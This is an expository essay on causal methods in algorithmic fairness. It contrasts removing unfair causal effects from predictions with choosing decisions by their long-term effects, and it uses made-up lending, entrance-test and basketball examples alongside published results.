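# Working against and working with the data generating process in algorithmic fairness

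## Causal graphs, fairness criteria and the two approaches

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how statistical models, and the decisions people base on them, treat members of different social groups. These models learn from records of past loans, hires or arrests. The data generating process is the set of real mechanisms, social and technical, that produced the values in those records. If discrimination is one of those mechanisms, a model that learns the records accurately also learns the discrimination.

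Suppose a bank's records show that loan applicants from one group repay less often than applicants from another. The bank has reason to think that some of the gap arises because biased employers keep qualified members of the first group out of work. It could estimate how much of its forecast for an applicant traces back to group membership through that bias, and remove that part. Or it could predict how its approvals and refusals will affect both groups' finances over the coming years, and choose the lending rule that leads to the smallest gap between them. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) calls removing the unwanted effect working "against" the data generating process, and choosing decisions by their later effects working "with" it. Both approaches require a model of what causes what.

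### A causal model of the lender

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable and a probability distribution for the unobserved background factors. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) write such a model as a triple (U, V, F) in *Counterfactual Fairness*. U is the set of background factors, which nothing else in the model causes. V is the set of observable variables, and F contains one function for each of them, which computes its value from its direct causes and its own background factors. The arrows never form a loop, so the background factors determine the values of all the other variables and are the only source of randomness in the model.

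Kusner and colleagues sketch a lending model in which group membership affects default by way of employment. A version with made-up numbers will serve here. Let A be the protected attribute, the characteristic on which discrimination is at issue, with A = 1 for the group that repays less. Half the applicants belong to each group. There are three further background factors:

- Q, qualifications: 80 percent of applicants have them (Q = 1), in both groups alike.
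- B, the employer an applicant meets: half of employers are biased (B = 1).
- M, the rest of the applicant's finances: comfortable for 20 percent, tight for 70 percent, hopeless for 10 percent.

Employment E, repayment Y and the bank's decision D then follow from these equations:

E = 1 if Q = 1 and either B = 0 or A = 0; otherwise E = 0

Y = 1 if M is comfortable, or if M is tight and E = 1; otherwise Y = 0

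D = 1 if E = 1; otherwise D = 0

The graph runs A → E → Y, with a second arrow from E to D. Y is whether the applicant would repay a loan, so it has a value even for people the bank turns away. Anyone with a job would repay with probability 0.9, and anyone without one would repay with probability 0.2. In group 0, 80 percent have jobs and 76 percent would repay. In group 1, 40 percent have jobs and 48 percent would repay.

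In the bank's records, everyone who received a loan had a job, and 90 percent of them repaid, so P(Y = 1 | D = 1) = 0.9. This rate describes only people whom the bank picked for having jobs. If the bank lent to everybody, the repayment rate in this model would be P(Y = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.62, the average of 76 and 48 percent. The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's causal framework, represents an intervention that replaces the equation for D with D = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into D, as *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) describes. Approval then carries no information about employment, so the repayment rate among approved applicants is no longer the inflated 90 percent.

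Creager and colleagues also let the analyst replace one decision rule with another, rather than fix the decision at a single value. They call this a policy intervention, and it is the kind of intervention lenders usually care about. Estimating the results of a new rule from records made under the old one can be hard. Our bank never lent to anyone without a job, so it has no records of how such people repay. The 62 percent figure comes from the equations, which a real bank would have to get from somewhere else.

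A counterfactual concerns a particular person. For example, how likely would an applicant from group 1 who has no job have been to repay, had they belonged to group 0? Calculating this takes three steps.

1. *Abduction.* Use what is known about the person to update the probabilities of the background factors. A member of group 1 can be jobless for lack of qualifications (20 percent of the group) or because a qualified person met a biased employer (40 percent). For this applicant the chances are therefore one third and two thirds. The evidence tells us nothing new about M.
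2. *Action.* Replace the equation for A with A = 0.
3. *Prediction.* Run the equations again with the updated probabilities. A biased employer does no harm to a member of group 0, so the applicant now has a job with probability 2/3, and repays with probability (2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.2), which is also 2/3.

The applicant's actual probability of repaying is 0.2. The bank would miss the difference if it compared the applicant with real members of group 0 without jobs. They also repay with probability 0.2, so the bank might conclude that group membership makes no difference once employment is known. But those people are jobless because they lack qualifications, which is most likely not why our applicant is jobless. Kusner and colleagues insist on this point in defining counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's prediction would be the same had their protected attribute been different.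 The definition compares a person with the same person under another attribute, not with someone else who shares their recorded features. To make this comparison, the analyst must supply every equation, which Kusner and colleagues call a strong assumption.

### Label, prediction and decision

Three things in the lending example are easy to confuse. The label Y is the real outcome, repayment. The prediction Ŷ is a model's output for Y, and the decision D is what the bank does. Much of the literature uses one symbol for both the prediction and the decision. Kusner and colleagues, for instance, at one point let Ŷ stand for the actual decision to give the loan.

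Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, object that a forecast of repayment does not settle what the bank should do, because the interest rate and the business strategy matter too. For example, if a defaulter returns nothing, a loan at 10 percent interest breaks even only when the chance of repayment is at least 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. At 25 percent interest, the break-even point is 80 percent. With the same forecasts, our bank would refuse everybody at the lower rate and lend to everyone with a job at the higher one. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that "fair" and "unfair" should describe the whole system of prediction and decision rule, because the decisions are what affect people. The distinction between prediction and decision makes little practical difference when a fixed rule turns one into the other, but it matters a good deal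 when a human or a separate department decides. It also matters for the two approaches, since working against the process constrains the prediction Ŷ, while working with it means choosing the decision D.

Labels may be observed for only some people. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to them. *Tier Balancing* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses separate symbols for whether an applicant would repay, which is defined for everyone, and the repayment the lender observes, which is undefined for anyone it refused.

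### Three group criteria

The best-known fairness criteria compare rates between groups and need no causal graph. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an improvement on it, requires equal rates among people with the same real outcome:

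P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equality of opportunity keeps only the half of that condition which concerns the good outcome. Among people who would repay, each group must have the same chance of a positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

To judge decisions rather than predictions, one writes D in place of Ŷ, as Scantamburlo and colleagues do. Our bank predicts repayment for exactly the people it approves, so for it the two versions coincide, and it fails all three criteria:

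| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 76% | 48% |
| Approved | 80% | 40% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 95% | 75% |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 33% | 8% |

Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y) whenever repayment rates differ by group, whereas equalized odds always permits one. For example, a bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 76 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other, violating parity.

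The two criteria also conflict with each other. If the bank approved a share t of those who would repay and a share f of those who would not, with the same t and f in both groups, equalized odds would hold. The approval rates would be 0.76t + 0.24f and 0.48t + 0.52f, which differ by 0.28(t − f). Demographic parity would therefore hold as well only if t = f, which would make approval unrelated to repayment.

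Hardt and colleagues count it as a merit of equalized odds that the perfect predictor satisfies it. From the causal side, this looks like a weakness, because the employers' bias has already affected Y and the perfect predictor passes it on to the loan applicants. Kusner and colleagues make the same complaint about equality of opportunity, using the example of arrest records that reflect where the police patrol. They argue that if people in the data never had equal opportunity, enforcing the criterion will not remedy that.

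The table also can't show whether bias is at work. Every figure in it would be the same for a second town where no employer is biased but only 40 percent of group 1 have qualifications. Any unfairness in that town arises in schooling or earlier, not in hiring. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ, and they prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that differ in causal structure and, arguably, in fairness. They still keep to oblivious criteria, because going further requires subjective or causal assumptions about particular features. Causal fairness research makes those assumptions in order to tell the two towns apart.

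### Working against and working with the process

The contrast between the two approaches comes from section 7.3 of the survey by Tang and colleagues, posted in 2022 and published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023. Before that section, the survey covers static analysis, which assesses fairness on one fixed population, and dynamic analysis, which follows the population as decisions change it. The survey then discusses what causal reasoning can contribute and sorts the methods by how they treat the data generating process.

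In the survey's account, working against the process means identifying unwanted causal paths or effects, treating them as the discrimination, and making sure that the prediction is "not contaminated" by it. Counterfactual fairness takes this approach, as do path-specific methods, which block the influence of A along some arrows and allow it along others. Our bank would identify the path from group membership through biased hiring to repayment. It might then base its forecasts on an estimate of qualifications, which group membership does not affect in this model. The forecast for the jobless applicant would rise, but employers would hire as before and the applicant's actual chance of repaying would still be 20 percent.

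Someone working with the process "recognizes the limited control over the underlying data generating process" and studies how decisions and the population affect each other, looking for decisions that lead to a fairer future. This does not imply approval of the process. For the bank, it means taking the employers' behaviour as given and asking how a loan affects the person who receives it. The model above does not include this effect, since no arrow leaves D. The bank would have to add an arrow from today's decision to the applicant's finances at the next application and find out how strong the effect is.

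When using a causal model to work against the data generating process, the analyst must vary A and check whether the prediction changes, whereas working with the process requires varying the rule that determines D and examining how the population changes.

The survey makes three objections to working against the process:

- An analyst may misread the causal graph, for instance by taking a graph of how real repayment comes about as a graph of how a model computes its prediction.
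- Even when the graph is right, the real process it describes is rarely under the decision maker's control.
- A causal constraint on today's predictions may have harmful effects later on.

The survey accepts that a practitioner can often impose such a constraint on a predictor, since the practitioner creates the predictor. *Tier Balancing*, which shares two authors with the survey, uses nearly the same wording. In it, Tang and colleagues describe earlier causal criteria as "going against" the process and their own as "working with" it. They concede that eliminating an unfair causal path is a valid goal but doubt that it is the right means.

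A good answer to one question does not answer the other. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024), which covers algorithms in public employment services, makes this point about the gender gap in long-term unemployment. Unemployment is causally downstream of the risk score, so the score's fairness is not evidence about whether a policy that uses it will widen the gap. Conversely, a lending rule that narrows the gap in ten years may still treat this year's jobless applicant badly.

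A lender can ask both questions, and some researchers have built methods that do. *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a classifier trained to balance long-run fairness against fairness at each step and usefulness to the decision maker. In *Tier Balancing*, Tang and colleagues apply counterfactually fair decisions, which work against the data generating process, over repeated rounds to a population that responds to them. Under certain conditions, the gap between the groups' underlying circumstances can shrink from one round to the next, but this is not guaranteed and depends on how strongly the decisions affect those circumstances.

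## Removing unwanted causal effects from a prediction

To work against the data generating process, an analyst must first decide which effect of the protected attribute to remove. A made-up university entrance test shows what this involves. Scores arise as follows:

score = 60 − 6A − 4A + U

Applicants from group 1 lose 6 points because they get less coaching for the test, and 4 because they went to weaker schools. The graph therefore has two paths from A to the score, one through coaching and one through schooling. U is everything else that affects an applicant's score, and it averages zero in both groups. The university uses the score, perhaps after correcting it, as its prediction Ŷ of how well an applicant will do.

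An applicant from group 1 who scores 55 has U = 5, since 60 − 10 + U = 55. They would have scored 65 as a member of group 0, and 61 with group 0's coaching but their own schooling.

With only records of group membership and scores, the university can calculate the 10-point gap between the groups but can't split it into its 6-point and 4-point parts. To do that, it must also measure coaching and schooling and know how much each affects a score.

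### Direct and indirect discrimination

The survey by Tang and colleagues puts the main causal criteria into one notation. Let π be a set of paths from A to the prediction. The effect along π is zero if, for all values a and a′ of A and every possible prediction ŷ,

P(Ŷ = ŷ | do(A = a′ along π)) − P(Ŷ = ŷ | do(A = a)) = 0

In the first term, A takes the value a′ along the paths in π and keeps the value a along all the others.

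*No direct discrimination* applies this formula to the single arrow A → Ŷ. A university would violate it by deducting points for group membership itself, but not by using the raw score, because A then affects the prediction only through coaching and schooling.

*No indirect discrimination* applies the formula to every path through a "redlining" attribute, which is a feature other than the protected attribute that the institution cannot justify using. Postcodes are the usual example. If the university regards coaching as a redlining attribute, the raw score fails because group 1 loses 6 points along the path through coaching.

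Computing such an effect requires imagining a person who belongs to one group for some purposes and to the other group for the rest. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) write Y(a, M(a′)) for the outcome when A is a but an intermediate variable M has the value it would have had under a′. Their example is a nicotine patch, which gives its wearer the nicotine of a smoker and the smoke exposure of a non-smoker. The direct effect is then E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)], the indirect effect is E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))], and the two add up to the total average effect of A. They find the same idea in a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

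A causal effect can differ greatly from the observed gap between groups. In one hypothetical case, an employer hires 6.0 percent of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.2 percent of those without, so convictions appear not to matter. But the employer prefers men, and in this pool nearly all the men have convictions and nearly all the women have none. If convictions were distributed randomly among applicants, the employer would hire 3.5 percent of those with one and 12.5 percent of those without. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) gives a general framework for splitting an observed gap into the contributions of different causal mechanisms, and connects these to the legal doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact.

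### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) remark in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that judging every path separately is tedious, so they label variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A proxy is a descendant of A, such as an applicant's name, that should not affect the prediction.

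A prediction exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if some directed path runs from A to Ŷ without passing through a resolving variable. This sceptical criterion treats every path as suspect until the analyst justifies it. If the university accepts schooling as a resolving variable but not coaching, the raw score exhibits unresolved discrimination along the coaching path.

The criterion for *proxy discrimination* starts from the opposite presumption and objects only to influence that comes through a proxy P. A prediction is free of it if, for all values p and p′,

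P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

The intervention here is on the proxy, which avoids the disputed question of whether anyone can intervene on race or gender.

Kilbertus and colleagues work out the removal for linear equations. Suppose a feature X depends on A and on the proxy, so that X = αA + βP + N, where N is noise, and the prediction is Ŷ = λ₁P + λ₂X. Setting P = p and substituting gives

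Ŷ = (λ₁ + λ₂β)p + λ₂(αA + N)

The value p drops out if λ₁ = −λ₂β, which leaves Ŷ = λ₂(X − βP). The predictor must therefore take the proxy as an input to cancel the proxy's influence on X. β must be the causal effect of P on X. A simple regression of X on P would usually give a different number, because A influences both variables.

If the university treated coaching as a proxy, it would subtract the points each applicant gained from coaching, whatever the reason they had it. An applicant from group 0 who happened to get no coaching would also benefit. Removing the effect of A through coaching, by contrast, corrects only for the part of the difference that group membership causes.

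Unresolved discrimination is harder to remove. A predictor that has A as an input can offset A's unwanted influence on a feature. For a predictor without A, Kilbertus and colleagues find no general way to cancel that influence except to drop the feature, which also removes any acceptable influence it carries. So a university that hides group membership from its admissions software can't add back the 6 points.

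### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness forbids the effect of A along every path, and it does so for each individual. In the notation of Kusner and colleagues, a prediction satisfies it if, for every person with features X = x and attribute A = a, and for every other value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Each subscript shows the value the analyst sets A to. An equality of averages, P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′)), would be weaker, because it could hold even if a predictor strongly harmed half the people because of their group and strongly favoured the other half.

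The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from variables that do not descend from A in the graph. In the test example the score does descend from A, but U does not. The prediction 60 + U is counterfactually fair and gives our applicant 65. In practice nobody records U, so Kusner and colleagues infer it:

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of the background factors from their probability distribution given that person's A and X.
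2. Train a predictor on these values, together with any recorded features that do not descend from A.
3. For a new person, infer the background factors from A and X in the same way, and average the predictions over them.

"Counterfactual Fairness" distinguishes three levels of assumption. At Level 1, the analyst uses only recorded features that A does not causally affect, and needs to know little more than which features those are. There may be no such features, because demographic attributes affect so much. Level 2 adds unobserved background variables that are probabilistically related to the recorded ones. Level 3 uses exact equations with an error term, as the test example does, and the error term becomes the input to the predictor.

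Inferring the causes of an outcome can require the protected attribute, and leaving it out can make a prediction less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than other drivers. Let X = αA + βU be the preference for red cars and Y = γU the accident rate, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. If the insurer regresses Y on X alone, it will charge members of that race more because they prefer red cars. A regression on both X and A yields (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which equals γU, so the effect of race cancels exactly. This works because race has no effect on accidents in the example. Where A does affect the label, an ordinary regression on both variables reproduces that effect, and the analyst has to infer U explicitly.

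### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their entrance exam (LSAT) score, earlier grade-point average, race and sex. They trained on 80 percent of the students and tested on the rest.

They believed that race and sex affect both earlier grades and exam scores, which left no features for Level 1. For Level 2, they assumed that a student's unobserved knowledge influences all three academic measures, along with race and sex, and that this knowledge is independent of race and sex. They inferred each student's knowledge and used only that to make predictions. For Level 3, they predicted the exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, then used the residuals, the parts those predictions left unexplained, as inputs.

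In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) reran the comparison and added a simple benchmark that rescales each race and sex group's scores to the mean and spread of the whole population. The errors below are root mean squared errors in the predicted first-year grade.

| Predictor | Kusner and colleagues | Rosenblatt and Witter |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 | 0.881 |
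| Race and sex left out | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| Inferred knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Residuals (Level 3) | 0.918 | 0.908 |
| Rescaling within groups | not tested | 0.919 |

In the original experiment, the fair predictors had errors 5 to 6 percent larger than those of the predictor with all features. The increase is modest, and it is hard to say how much of it is a real loss. Kusner and colleagues think the first-year grades themselves are biased by race and sex, so predictions that ignore the bias should differ somewhat from those grades.

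They also checked the two ordinary predictors for counterfactual fairness. They assumed the Level 2 model was true, generated students from it, changed the students' race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, but changing sex hardly did, because in the fitted model sex has little effect on the exam or earlier grades. The check shows how the predictors behave if the model is right. It can't test whether the model is right, and Kusner and colleagues don't claim it does.

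### Blocking some paths and allowing others

A university that objects to the coaching gap but accepts the schooling gap needs a criterion for individuals that covers only some paths. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, give a definition that contains most of the earlier ones. Let O = o be whatever the analyst chooses to hold as known about a person or group. Then path-specific counterfactual fairness requires

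P(Ŷ_{A←a′ along π, A←a elsewhere}(U) = ŷ | O = o) − P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = ŷ | O = o) = 0

Different choices of π and O give different criteria:

| Criterion | Paths in π | What O contains |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect | all | nothing |
| No direct discrimination | A → Ŷ only | nothing, or A |
| No indirect discrimination | those through redlining attributes | nothing, or A |
| Counterfactual fairness | all | A and X |
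| Individual indirect discrimination | those through redlining attributes | A and X |

Wu and colleagues also allow any difference smaller than a tolerance τ. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) states a similar requirement for the decision D rather than the prediction, with each person's actual group as the baseline.

Nabi and Shpitser enforce such a criterion through constrained estimation. They choose the model parameters that make the data most likely, considering only parameters for which the estimated effect along the unfair paths lies between two chosen bounds. They describe the result as the "fair world" closest to the real one. But a new applicant comes from the real world, so their features reflect the unfair effect. The method therefore ignores the applicant's values for the affected features and averages over the values they might have had in the fair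 world.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018) object in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* that this averaging discards too much information, and the test example supports them. Suppose the constrained model keeps the 4-point schooling gap and removes the coaching gap. If the university averages over scores, everyone in group 1 gets 56, and the prediction no longer reflects our applicant's U = 5. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct each affected variable and keep the rest of the information in it. In a linear model, this means subtracting the unfair effect from the ordinary prediction, which gives 55 − (−6) = 61. Inferring U = 5 and running the equation again without the coaching term is equivalent. For more complicated relationships, they train neural networks to infer the background factors. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests a related approach, extracting background variables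 that are fair with respect to the chosen paths and training any predictor on them.

The reported accuracies depend heavily on the dataset:

| Task and effect removed | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending; direct effect of race | Nabi and Shpitser | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Income above $50,000; direct effect of sex and effect through marital status | Nabi and Shpitser | 82% | 72% |
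| The same | Chiappa and Gillam | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Credit risk; direct effect of sex and effect through savings and housing | Chiappa and Gillam | 76.0% | 76.0% |

In the reoffending data, from a Florida county, Nabi and Shpitser estimated that being African-American rather than Caucasian multiplied the odds of a positive prediction by 1.3 along the direct path. They constrained this figure to between 0.95 and 1.05. Dropping race from the model instead reduced accuracy more than this constraint did, to 64.0 percent. In the income data, dropping sex did not reduce accuracy, but it left the effect through marital status in place.

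The income figures for Chiappa and Gillam come from one stage of training. When they trained for longer, accuracy fell to 74 percent, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier. Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model reached only 72 percent, so it had lost nearly all its predictive value. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) keeps Nabi and Shpitser's view of discrimination and treats the task as minimizing expected error subject to limits on the unfair effects.

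### Sixty-five or sixty-one

If the university admits everyone above 63, it admits our applicant when it removes every effect of A, but not when it removes only the effect of coaching. Both numbers are calculated from the same graph, equation and data, which can't be used to decide which number is preferable.

The reasons for choosing one score over another have to come from elsewhere. Someone who favours 61 might say that coaching teaches tricks for passing the test, while weak schooling leaves gaps in knowledge that will matter in the lectures. Someone who favours 65 might answer that the applicant chose neither their school nor their coaching, and that a university is the right place to fill the gaps. One could also remove only the schooling effect, which gives 59, or leave the score at 55.

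In the literature's standard example, 1970s data on graduate admissions at Berkeley, the university admitted 45.5 percent of male applicants and 30.4 percent of female applicants, largely because women tended to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. Chiappa and Gillam consider the effect of sex on admission through choice of department not to be unfair. Kusner and colleagues agree if the applicant controlled the choice, in which case they say free will overrides any cultural conditions behind it. A reader who believes that schools steered girls away from certain subjects could accept the same causal graph and still call that path unfair.

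Nabi and Shpitser say that which causal paths count as unfair depends on the domain. A strength test that fewer women pass may be acceptable in hiring for construction work but not for accounting, even though the causal graph is the same in both cases.

### When the data do not determine the effect

Even after making the moral choice, the analyst may be unable to calculate the effect. If an unobserved factor, such as parental ambition, affects both coaching and scores, the path-specific effect may be unidentifiable, meaning that two causal models fit the data equally well but imply different effects.

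Nabi and Shpitser consider three responses. The analyst can try to measure the hidden cause. If that fails, the analyst can constrain a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable, though this limits the unfair effect only if the effects along all those paths have the same sign. The last resort is to calculate bounds on the unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, calling this "redefining success". In areas such as predicting reoffending, they would rather have no correction today than a faulty one that preserves discrimination.

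Wu and colleagues offer a general method for computing the bounds. It requires the causal graph but not the equations, and it allows for hidden common causes. The method sorts people into types by how they would respond to each value of a variable's causes, then searches over all mixtures of these types that fit the data.

In the lending example, 76 percent of group 0 and 48 percent of group 1 in the bank's town would repay a loan. These rates do not determine how likely it is that a member of group 1 who would not repay would have repaid as a member of group 0. There are four types of people: those who repay whatever their group, those who never repay, those who repay only as members of group 0, and those who repay only as members of group 1. If the mixture of types is the same in both groups, the share who repay only as members of group 0 can be anything from 28 to 52 percent. Since 52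 percent of group 1 would not repay, the probability that one of them would have repaid as a member of group 0 lies between 28/52, about 54 percent, and 100 percent. The bank's equations give 54 percent because, in them, belonging to group 1 never helps anyone repay, but the repayment rates alone do not rule out higher figures.

If the model omits a term that is present in the real process, the inferred background factor includes that term's influence and ends up depending on A, so a correction based on the factor leaves part of the effect in place. Chiappa and Gillam therefore penalize any dependence between the factor and A during training. Kusner and colleagues had argued that such a penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, since a correct causal model would need no adjustment. This holds when the model is correct, but an analyst rarely knows whether it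 is. The penalty can give the inferred factor a similar distribution across groups, but it cannot ensure that the factor is what would have stayed the same for a particular person had their group been different.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" equivalent to demographic parity, which for scores means the same distribution in each group. If the two were equivalent, causal modeling would be unnecessary.

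Half of their argument is sound. If the background factors are independent of A, a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity. Changing A changes no one's prediction, and the mixture of background factors is the same in both groups, so the predictions have the same distribution in both. In the test example, 60 + U averages 60 in each group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of the Berkeley case without hidden common causes. The implication is useful when the equations are unknown, because a statistical test that rejects demographic parity then also rejects counterfactual fairness. It also makes counterfactual fairness in its basic form the wrong criterion for someone who accepts department choice, because the overall gap in admission rates is enough to violate it, whatever happened within departments.

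The converse is disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the background factor, and define a new predictor that returns this factor. Changing A does not change the new predictor's output, so it counts as counterfactually fair. Their claim concerns the case in which the analyst starts with a predictor and may choose the causal model to suit it, and they acknowledge that the result fails when somebody else has already specified the model.

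Ricardo Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, rejects this step in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He argues that it mistakes a mathematical construct for a real cause. Labeling a number U does not make it a fact about a person that would stay the same if the person's group changed.

Silva's counterexample applies to the entrance test. The equation assumes that an applicant has one U, the same in both groups. Suppose an applicant would have U₀ as a member of group 0 and U₁ as a member of group 1. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and equal spread, and their correlation is ρ. Our applicant has U₁ = 5, so their expected score as a member of group 0 is 60 + 5ρ, which is 65 if ρ = 1, 62.5 if ρ = 0.5 and 60 if ρ = 0. We can't estimate ρ from any dataset, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. Adding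 10 points to every score in group 1 produces demographic parity for any value of ρ, but counterfactual fairness only if ρ = 1.

So the equivalence depends on a strong causal assumption. Silva's objection seems to me decisive against the general claim, but it also weakens the other side's case, because the figure of 65 depends on an assumption that no experiment could check. Kusner and colleagues themselves said this of structural equations in general.

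The equivalence also no longer holds once the analyst allows some paths. If the university removes only the coaching effect, the corrected scores average 60 in group 0 and 56 in group 1, which violates demographic parity by design.

Rosenblatt and Witter's rerun of the law school experiment supports their case less than it first appears to. They report that their simple benchmarks beat the three causal methods on fairness and accuracy, yet the Level 3 predictor had a lower error than either benchmark. Its predictions differed clearly between race and sex groups, while those of the Level 2 predictor did not. If the Level 3 model were correct, its residuals would be independent of race and sex and its predictions would satisfy demographic parity. The group differences are therefore evidence against that model of the law school data, and Silva makes the same point about misspecified models.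 Rosenblatt and Witter's Level 1 also uses every feature except race and sex, whereas Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 excludes anything that race or sex affects.

### What the correction changes

When the causal model is right, these methods remove the effects they target. If a university replaces the raw score with 60 + U, group membership no longer affects the prediction. If it removes only the coaching effect, the other effect remains in the prediction. The university can make either change without the cooperation of schools or coaching firms because it controls the prediction rule.

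Correcting a prediction does not change the applicant's circumstances. Silva grants that a student with a corrected score may still face worse odds of graduating, and that a business owner whose customers are prejudiced may still default on a loan. Silva suggests using an ordinary forecast to screen out extreme cases, then ranking the remaining candidates by the counterfactually fair forecast. Public or charitable funds could then cover part of the loss on failed loans, and universities could make it easier for struggling students to transfer to a programme that suits them better.

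## What the causal graph represents

Every correction described so far starts from a causal graph. In their survey, Tang and colleagues argue that researchers often use a graph of the wrong thing. A more basic objection is that race and gender may not be separate variables. If they aren't, no graph could isolate their effects as these methods require.

### The basketball example

Tang and colleagues imagine a dataset of basketball players with four variables. Gender affects a player's height, height determines the player's position on court, and position determines how many points the player scores in a season:

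gender → height → position → points

An analyst then trains a regression to predict points from the other three variables. The graph of the predicted points has an arrow from each of these inputs to the prediction, whether or not the input directly affects real points. In the graph of the real points, only position has an arrow to points.

A made-up case shows why the extra arrows matter. Suppose each centimetre of height adds 2 points a season through its effect on position, and men are on average 15 cm taller than women. The analyst has no record of positions, and the recorded heights contain errors. If the standard deviation is 8 cm for true heights within each gender and 4 cm for the errors, the best linear prediction gives 1.6 points per recorded centimetre and adds 6 points for men, because gender helps to correct the errors in height. Gender therefore has a direct effect on the prediction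 but none on real points, so an auditor who used the graph of real points to audit the prediction would miss that effect.

A prediction can share the label's graph if the analyst models each step of the chain and infers the points from the result. This usually requires the equations as well as the graph.

### Three readings of a graph

A reader who finds a causal graph in a paper on fairness could take it in three ways, according to Tang and colleagues:

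- The researchers recovered it from data with a causal discovery algorithm.
- They assumed it, because they believe the real world works this way.
- They think it would hold in an ideal world without discrimination.

A discovered graph usually depends on assumptions too. The basketball chain and the same chain with every arrow reversed imply the same statistical independences, so data on these four variables may not distinguish them. If there are no hidden common causes, knowing that height does not cause gender settles the direction of every arrow.

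Discovered and assumed graphs both describe the present world, so someone has to judge separately which arrows are unfair. An ideal graph already contains that judgement. If someone thinks that coaches should not assign positions by height, their ideal graph has no arrow from height to position. They can't use a model of the present world, which has that arrow, to calculate how many points players would score in the ideal world. They also can't use the ideal graph to measure how much height influences positions today.

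### Four ways to audit a prediction

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the predicted points are counterfactually fair. Tang and colleagues describe four strategies, and find something wrong with each:

| The auditor's graph | How the prediction is really produced | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| The graph of real points, with predicted points put in their place | Regression | The arrows from gender and height into the prediction are missing |
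| The same | Inference along the chain | The graph is right, but the auditor's equations may differ from the builder's |
| An ideal world, with predicted points in place of real ones | Regression | The graph fits neither the present world nor the regression |
| An arrow from every input into the prediction | Regression | The graph is right, but it describes the regression rather than how players come to score points |

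The auditor and the builder might draw the same graph but use different equations. For example, the auditor might assume that players' positions get gradually closer to the basket as height increases, while the builder's model assigns everyone above 205 cm to centre. The two would then disagree about how a change of gender affects a player's predicted points.

Tang and colleagues say that variants of the strategy in the first row are not uncommon, and cite Kilbertus, Kusner, Wu and their colleagues. This criticism seems too harsh for at least some of that work. Kusner and colleagues ran their actual predictors on the simulated law students, and Kilbertus and colleagues gave the predictor its own equation, so both accounted for how the prediction uses its inputs.

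### Moving the criteria to the label

The survey's remedy is to apply causal criteria to the label Y, using a graph of how Y arises in the present world. Counterfactual fairness then becomes

P(Y_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Tang and colleagues redefine direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and path-specific counterfactual fairness in the same way. These criteria are meant to detect discrimination in the world and do not include a predictor. For predictions, the survey recommends statistical criteria such as demographic parity and equalized odds, assuming the data have already passed the causal test.

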